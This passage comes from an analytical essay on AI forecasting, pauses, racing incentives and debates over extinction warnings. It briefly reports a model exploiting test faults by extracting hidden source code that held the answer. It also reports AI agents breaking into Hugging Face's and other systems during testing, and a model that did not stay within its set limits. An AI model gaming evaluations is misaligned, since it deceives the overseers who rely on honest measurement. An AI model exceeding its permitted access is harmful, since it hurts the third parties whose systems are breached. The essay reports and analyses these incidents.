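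where *t* is the time a task takes a person and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the system succeeds half the time, so *h* is its "50% time horizon". It measures how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system works, since AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

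In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A tenfold rise from 16 hours to 160, roughly a month of full-time work, would take about 3.3 doublings (log₂10). If the horizon doubles every *d* months, that is about 3.3*d* months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Tenfold rise | With a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, measured in January 2026 | 10 months | 22 months |
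| 3.6 months | Press account of METR's November 2026 update | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | Figure that press accounts often give for METR's chart | 13 months | 25 months |
| 7 months | Full series since 2019 | 23 months | 35 months |

The halt adds 12 months in every row because the calculation assumes that everyone observes it and that progress then resumes at the old pace, but neither is certain. If companies kept buying chips and developing methods during the halt, the horizon might double every three months afterwards instead of every four. The tenfold rise would then take 22 months in total, and the halt would have delayed it by less than nine. A permanent slowdown could delay the rise more than the one-year halt. If a government halved the rate of growth, so that the horizon doubled every eight months, the tenfold rise would take about 27 months.

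The trend depends on at least three things that people can refuse to continue. One is spending. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025, an increase of about 37% a year that investors had to approve each time. El Louadi concludes that people buy progress in AI with resources they control. Fisher and Severini cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may halve about every 13 years. If so, even steady progress requires research effort to double over the same period.

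AI development also depends on chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips companies may sell to China. AI development also depends on government permission, because governments decide whether companies may build data centres, connect them to the power grid and train models in them without restriction. Most governments have allowed this so far, so METR's chart covers a period in which hardly anyone with the power to slow AI tried to.

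### Problems with measuring the trend

The table also shows how much the forecast depends on the starting date. METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last two figures come from a revised set of tasks, and the revision alone shortened both. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable systems at the time, the horizon was 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729 minutes.

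METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The extrapolation from 16 hours to 160 therefore lies outside the reliable range. METR also explains there why it fits an exponential rather than an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. It has seen no slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

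Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the system exploited faults in the test. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Evaluators could count such a run as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and each choice gives a different horizon.

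On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a time horizon of about a working week for recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

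Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks included designing new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI systems' designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error on problems where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to appear. Fisher and Severini cite work from 2021 and 2023 that drew much the same distinction between easy and hard tasks for AI. Forecasters who use the trend to predict a date for AGI have to assume that progress on checkable work will carry over to work that needs judgement.

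### What forecasters say in reply

The AI Futures Project states that its 2026 dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This leaves open whether people will allow that pace, so Step 2 of the determinism charge fails here, as it does against conditional forecasts generally.

However, a forecast that assumes the fastest path is less informative. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 on that path, but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent this. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Forecasters should give both the 50% and the 35%, because readers who see only the first will overestimate how soon AGI is likely to arrive, and those who see only the second can't tell how much depends on slowing down. Critics who want forecasts to include human agency are in effect asking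 for the chance that people will slow development, which is 30% in this example.

Another reply is that anyone who asks for a pause must think that a pause would make a difference. Loi and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, as an example of determinism with a pessimistic tone, yet Yudkowsky is calling for development to be stopped. El Louadi makes a similar mistake when he includes Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among works that treat catastrophe as almost certain within a decade. The catastrophe in the book's title is conditional on someone building the AI.

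The charge of determinism fits part of Yudkowsky's view. He thinks that once anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, almost nothing people do afterwards will save them. This is close to saying that the technology determines its effects, though he denies that it is inevitable. Critics would do better to argue about whether people could control such a system than to remind him that people can choose not to build it.

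Forecasters can be sure of a trend and still deny that it is inevitable. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, might be less than a year away. He expected it to go badly and probably kill everyone. But in the same passage he wrote "We could stop the labs" and added that the companies could also choose to stop.

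### Mechanize and Bostrom's completion conjecture

The avowed determinists are among the optimists. In 2025 Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that three former AI forecasters founded that year to automate all work, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*.

1. Inventions appear once the knowledge and materials they need are available, and several people often make the same one at nearly the same time.
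2. Societies that had no contact with each other have developed many of the same things.
3. So people discover technologies in an order that nature largely sets.
4. When a technology offers a large economic or military advantage, societies that refuse it lose out to those that adopt it.
5. Automating all work would offer such an advantage, so it will happen, and people can only decide whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

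There is good evidence for step 1. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. But this shows only that an invention is hard to prevent once it is within reach. Societies have used similar inventions very differently. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled toy animals but no carts, probably because they had no horses or oxen to pull them.

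Step 4 is a stronger version of the competitive mechanism Dafoe describes, and it has the same weakness, since competitors can sometimes agree to restrain one another. The essay also does little to settle how fast automation will come or who will control it, which are the things most people want to influence. Mechanize sells training environments to AI companies, so its founders profit if others believe them, though that doesn't make them wrong.

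Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* sounds similar but is a much weaker claim. He proposed that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is conditional and gives no date. A capability with a 2% chance of appearing each year would almost certainly appear eventually, but it would have only about an even chance of appearing within 34 years. Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would make no sense if the order of inventions were fixed.

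No case could refute the conjecture, because Bostrom can answer that people may still develop a technology they have left alone for a century. The history of restraint is therefore better evidence against the claim by Mechanize's founders that people have little control even over the next few decades.

### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts has collected cases in which people held back from a technology despite large potential gains. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), its founder Katja Grace lists nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering and much medical research. She also cites vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. One American agency, acting out of ordinary caution and with no treaty requiring it, in effect blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until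 the 2000s.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a study of technological restraint and its lessons for AI. He argues that cases of restraint are easy to overlook because a programme cancelled early leaves a few files rather than factories and museum pieces, and historians may later assume that it would never have worked. States have shown considerable restraint even with nuclear weapons, despite the military advantage they give. Sweden worked towards a bomb but gave up in the 1960s, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

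These cases refute the claim that people always develop whatever is useful, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody could stop AI. Somebody went looking for the examples in both lists, so we can't use them to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Some of the technologies were also less tempting than they seem. Nuclear power stations were expensive as well as unpopular, and human cloning would make hardly anyone rich. AI, by contrast, already earns its developers billions, and a company can copy a finished system in minutes.

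Temporary restraint is probably a closer comparison. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions. The work resumed under safety rules about as soon as they were written, and the field grew into a large industry.

### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies provided some evidence in 2026 on whether development can be steered. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company afterwards stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, as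 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the system had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that AI executives were jointly calling for slower research at the time.

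A determinist would have had trouble predicting that OpenAI, while competing hard with Anthropic and Google, would stop work that it had the money and technical ability to continue.

But the pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that this was the first of its public releases that OpenAI rated "High" for the ability to improve AI. If the horizon on METR's chart doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week halt in training would leave it less than a tenth shorter than otherwise, which is well within the margin of error for a single system.

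Anthropic's record is mixed in a different way. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy was that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Dafoe's account of competition would lead one to expect this change. In August, however, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It was evidently more willing to pause in response to a particular problem than to commit in advance to pausing.

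Companies can therefore steer AI to some extent, at least for weeks at a time and in response to faults they have found in their own systems. Nobody has yet tested whether governments could make all companies slow down together for a year, which is the case the extrapolation describes.

### Forecasts that were too high or too low

Extrapolation has produced some bad forecasts. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasts that trends would level off have also been wrong. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to history, estimated that internet use would settle at around 72% of the population, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United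 States at about 92% and still rising.

More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said recent test results suggested that the median expert in its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

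One part of El Louadi's sceptical paper soon became dated. In November 2025 he wrote that nobody had observed recursive self-improvement, and he cited falling gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, as a sign of diminishing returns. The best systems already scored close to the maximum on that exam, so their gains had to shrink even if their abilities were still growing quickly. A year later METR conducted a study inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. People still directed the work, so it wasn't the autonomous process El Louadi meant. Anthropic also had parts of the report redacted, including the analysis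 of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Mowshowitz thinks these results put AI several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Both could be right, because AI might speed up research by doing many short tasks well while still failing at long and messy ones. Whose account is the better guide to AGI depends on whether the long tasks are necessary for it.

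METR's trend is evidence only about how fast AI progresses while companies spend more each year and governments let them. Even a perfect forecasting record would therefore not show that AI development is beyond control.

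## What AI forecasts do to companies, governments and the public

Forecasts help shape what people think is coming, which partly determines whether anyone slows AI development. Step 5 of the determinism charge is that predicting disaster does harm. People who hear the prediction might give up trying to prevent the disaster, or they might rush to build what the forecaster warned about, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling.

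### How a forecast can start a race

Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to race for AGI. If AGI is within reach, the developer will gain 100 units by racing, or 20 by holding back and following the winner. If AGI is out of reach, it will gain nothing either way. Racing costs 30 units in both cases. Let *p* be the developer's probability that AGI is within reach. The expected value of racing is 100*p* − 30 and that of holding back is 20*p*, so racing is the better choice when 80*p* > 30, or *p* > 0.375. A forecast that raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 will therefore persuade this developer to race, even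 if the forecast is wrong.

Most warnings also contain a second claim, that racing is dangerous. Let *r* be the developer's probability that racing will cause a disaster that costs it 200 units. Racing now pays only if

80*p* − 30 > 200*r*.

| Believed chance that AGI is within reach | Gain from racing, ignoring the danger | Racing stops paying when *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6 | Never pays |
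| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 50% | 10 | 5% |
| 75% | 30 | 15% |
| 100% | 50 | 25% |

The same forecast can therefore speed up a race or slow it down. If a developer hears that AGI is near and dangerous, and so raises *p* from 30% to 50% and *r* to 10%, it will hold back. If it believes that AGI is near but puts the danger at only 2%, it will race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns about the dangers of AGI, but he may have helped speed up its development. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's criticism may have influenced what Altman wrote, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

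The example so far assumes that the developer can avoid the danger by holding back. Suppose instead that a rival is already racing, which creates a 10% chance of disaster for everyone, and that a second racer would raise this to 12%. If *p* is 50% and the developer still expects to overtake its rival, racing is worth 50 − 30 − 24, or −4, and holding back is worth 10 − 20, or −10. The developer will race, although it would be better off if nobody did. Even if a warning convinces it that the danger is serious, it may still race unless it also believes that its own restraint would make a difference.

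In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, O'Sullivan describes companies that justify their speed by pointing to competitors that might be less careful. He adds that AGI forecasts attract money and researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI, so the future "narrows to match the prediction". This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much of the money the forecasts attracted. ChatGPT gained tens of millions of users within months, which would have attracted investors anyway.

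### Company leaders who ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. (A letter in July had a very similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*.) He wrote that across the industry, AI systems were starting to help build their successors. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to letting in evaluators. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to accept outside evaluators too.

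This is roughly what we would expect from the example with a rival. A company can admit evaluators without losing much of its lead, but if it slows down alone, it may lose that lead to a competitor. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. One large company that keeps racing can convince the others that their restraint is pointless.

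The essay is some evidence against the claim that people who believe AGI is near can only race towards it. What prompted the essay is less clear. The letter came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by the time of the essay Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own systems. Amodei had also been warning about AI for years. OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, but its staff may have learned from earlier forecasts to treat such failures as a sign of something worse, and we can't test whether OpenAI would have paused without those forecasts.

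Amodei may also have the kind of commercial motive that Marc Andreessen attributes to executives who ask for regulation, so we can't judge from the essay alone how frightened he is.

### Governments after the 2023 statement

The one-sentence statement on extinction reached senior politicians quickly. Thirteen days after its publication, António Guterres told reporters at the United Nations that the alarm was loudest among AI's own developers and that "we must take those warnings seriously" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He used the warning to get attention for a present problem. He was presenting a policy on misinformation, and The Star's *UN chief proposes code to tackle 'grave' misinformation* (2023) reports that he also said alarm about AI must not obscure the harm digital platforms were already doing.

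That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. ANSA (2023) reports that she called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI. It resembles her proposal, but several other people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had also asked for such a body.

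Bareis and colleagues think that the story of catastrophic AI was already creating "political lock-in effects". They mention von der Leyen's speech, the Californian bill SB 1047, and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to help write a European code of practice. Bengio is a leading AI researcher who warns about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test their largest models for safety and made them liable for some harms.

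SB 1047 is poor evidence of lock-in, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it didn't cover smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, and might burden California's AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The warnings probably helped put both bills on the agenda, but they didn't determine what became law.

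Bareis and colleagues also cite Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump as a striking case of such thinking combining with political power, since Musk has called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. But Trump adopted the opposite policy despite his ally's fears. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

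Timing makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one warning. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and the extinction statement at the end of May. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and committees of the European Parliament voted to add rules for general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the statement. A politician who quotes a warning may be acting on it, or may be using it to support something already planned. To tell which, researchers would need drafts from before and after the warning, or frank interviews with the drafters.

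### The argument that warnings distract from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings think the warnings do harm by taking attention away from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

1. Talk of existential risk increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
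2. It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies direct public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that don't exist yet.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
6. So it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT explains the rise better than talk of extinction does. They note that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing dangers down. On the fourth effect, they point out that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes. They conclude that the argument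 is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent on cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, so readers may want to check the paper's examples carefully. One example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which two papers describe accurately but interpret differently. Swoboda and colleagues cite its coverage of bias, fraud and lost jobs as evidence that politicians were still dealing with present harms. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence that they were not, because it placed its strongest duties on developers of very large future models.

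People can agree on how much attention present harms receive and still disagree about whether warnings of future AI risks distract from them. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to hold ten hearings on AI a year, all on present harms. After the warnings it holds thirty, eighteen of them on present harms. Hearings on present harms have nearly doubled, but their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. Whether the warnings distracted the committee depends on how many hearings on present harms it would have held without them. If ChatGPT alone would have led it to hold twenty-five, the warnings displaced seven. Swoboda and colleagues show that attention to present harms has not collapsed, but it could still be lower than it would have been without the warnings.

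Calling the future danger a "distraction" also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial for taking this for granted. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough limit, he suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has a serious accident about once in ten million flights. By that standard, even people who think extinction very unlikely should want someone to work on the risk. The principle doesn't determine how many people should do so, or who should stop working on something else. Price recommends dealing with present and future risks together.

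### Headlines tested on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

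The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
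| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 false hypotheses would look true by chance.

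Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The third study did not reproduce this result. Its figures imply that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

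This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it can't show what years of such headlines do. Survey respondents can also rate every danger as serious, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

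The experiments also provide little evidence on whether warnings make people give up. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This gives step 5 only weak support, because a person who did nothing about AI before hearing a warning and does nothing afterwards has not become less determined. To show that warnings paralyse people, researchers would have to find people who were willing to act and became less willing after hearing one.

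### Warnings as advertising

The *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, also objected that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies, because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A chief executive who says his product might overpower humanity is also claiming it will be extremely capable. O'Sullivan thinks this explains much of the industry's behaviour. Executives who warn of disaster present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and therefore as needing a great deal of money and little supervision.

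Swoboda and colleagues find stoking fear of AI a strange way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters usually ask for more of it. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about dangers. On their argument, a company that profited from fear would have no need to do this. But a company could do both, by talking freely about what AI might do in ten years, which makes its products sound impressive, while keeping quiet about a fault in the product it sells today.

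Meta spent tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres even though Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, was openly sceptical of speculative predictions about AI. So a company can invest on this scale without frightening people about AI. But Meta could pay with advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors, and a dramatic account of the future may have helped them.

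The theory that AI risk warnings are advertising also has trouble explaining why many people with nothing to sell, including academics, signed the extinction statement. The theory avoids this problem if it is only about the effects of warnings, because a professor's sincere warning may still help a company raise money. Researchers could test whether warnings attract investment by comparing how investors respond to companies that warn and companies that don't.

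### How stories about risk narrow the choice of policy

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that shared pictures of the future influence which policies a government considers at all. They compare texts from three camps. *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts extinction unless governments build an international "off switch" for AI development. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* predicts abundance if governments leave markets alone. The research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that Timnit Gebru founded to study AI with the communities it affects, predicts that AI will deepen existing inequality unless communities gain power over it.

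Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three deterministic because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. But all three are conditional forecasts, so the label doesn't fit.

Their point about narrowing still holds despite this objection. If the only choices are a worldwide halt and extinction, there is little reason to discuss who should pay when an AI system gives bad medical advice, or whether police should use AI. DAIR's text at least includes the option of not building a system, which Andreessen's excludes.

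They find signs of such thinking in policy. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the assumption that more computing means more danger. The European AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk in advance, but a use that officials class as low-risk may turn out to be harmful. Britain's AI Security Institute seems more balanced to them because it studies both catastrophic risks and present ones.

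These rules may have more ordinary causes. Before anyone trains a model, officials can estimate how much computing it will need but can't measure its abilities. Any law meant to prevent harm, such as a building code, has to classify things before the harm occurs. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas in their three texts would reach policymakers. They also use only one text from each camp, so they can't show that the camps in general think this way.

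Governments also held deterministic views of AI before the risk of human extinction from it became a political issue. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Those strategies mostly promised growth and national strength, so governments did not need a prediction of disaster to start treating AI as something they could only prepare for.

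## Ways of acting on AI risk that depend less on forecasts

Forecasts of AI vary widely, and publishing them can help start the race they describe. Some writers therefore look for policies that make sense whichever forecast is right. They propose making institutions more resilient, concentrating on the AI that already exists, exploring several futures with the public, or agreeing in advance which test results should make a company stop. Each proposal still depends on some prediction, though usually a narrower one than the date of AGI or the probability of extinction.

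### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. A year later, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, described their alternative. Their examples of "normal" technologies are electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. Their argument separates four stages.

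1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: a person or a firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads, and workplaces, laws and habits change to suit it.

The later stages can be slow even when invention is fast. Electric power barely affected American productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed two decades of a similar process because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. Hospitals that bought a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic found that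 it missed two-thirds of cases. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to become resilient, able to absorb shocks and respond to unforeseen harm. After automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. Circuit breakers work in much the same way whatever caused the fall, so their designers didn't need to predict what would cause the next crash.

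The record of forecasts gives this proposal some support. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor praised the technical predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had made in 2021. His predictions about society were much less accurate, as he conceded. Most observers had also failed to foresee that some people would develop delusions while talking to chatbots, and many had predicted election manipulation that had not occurred. If social effects are this hard to predict, being able to react to them is probably more useful than listing expected harms.

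Slow diffusion is nonetheless a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They present it as the "median outcome" and attach no probabilities to it. But unlikely outcomes can still justify precautions, which is why people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Resilience is also a kind of insurance, but how well it works depends on how fast the technology spreads. Suppose a government needs four years to notice a harm, pass a law and enforce it. It can do this ten times while a technology spreads over forty years, but only once if the technology spreads in five.

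It is hard to establish even how fast AI is spreading now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers took three years to reach 20% of adults, so AI has spread faster by number of users, though it may have spread more slowly by hours of use.

Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027* have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to say what the world will look like in particular years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that 2027 would look much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think people could still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Alexander also replied to them at length and treated recursive self-improvement as a central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design.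 For example, a better AI system would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. Alexander objected that nothing about evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends far more on tools, including AI, than on biology. By their own account, the two sides were largely talking past each other.

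They agreed more about policy. In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that if this happened soon, the results would not be normal. They also agreed that companies should be more open about their systems, that outsiders should audit those systems, and that governments should employ people able to follow the industry. So people who disagree about almost every date can still agree on some measures, though not on the expensive ones.

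Some criticism of the essay is no better than the charge of pessimism. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want it to be true, but their preference isn't evidence about AI.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more serious difficulty. It happened during a test, before anyone had released OpenAI's agents or built a product on them, so slow adoption protected nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security would have contained them. The second point fits their view that the limits on an AI system should lie outside it. This is a reasonable answer, but it would leave society only the weeks of a company's private testing in which to intervene, instead of decades of gradual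 adoption.

A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend new work, points out that the argument for patience doesn't cover laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Other writers would focus policy mainly on those harms.

### Attention to the present

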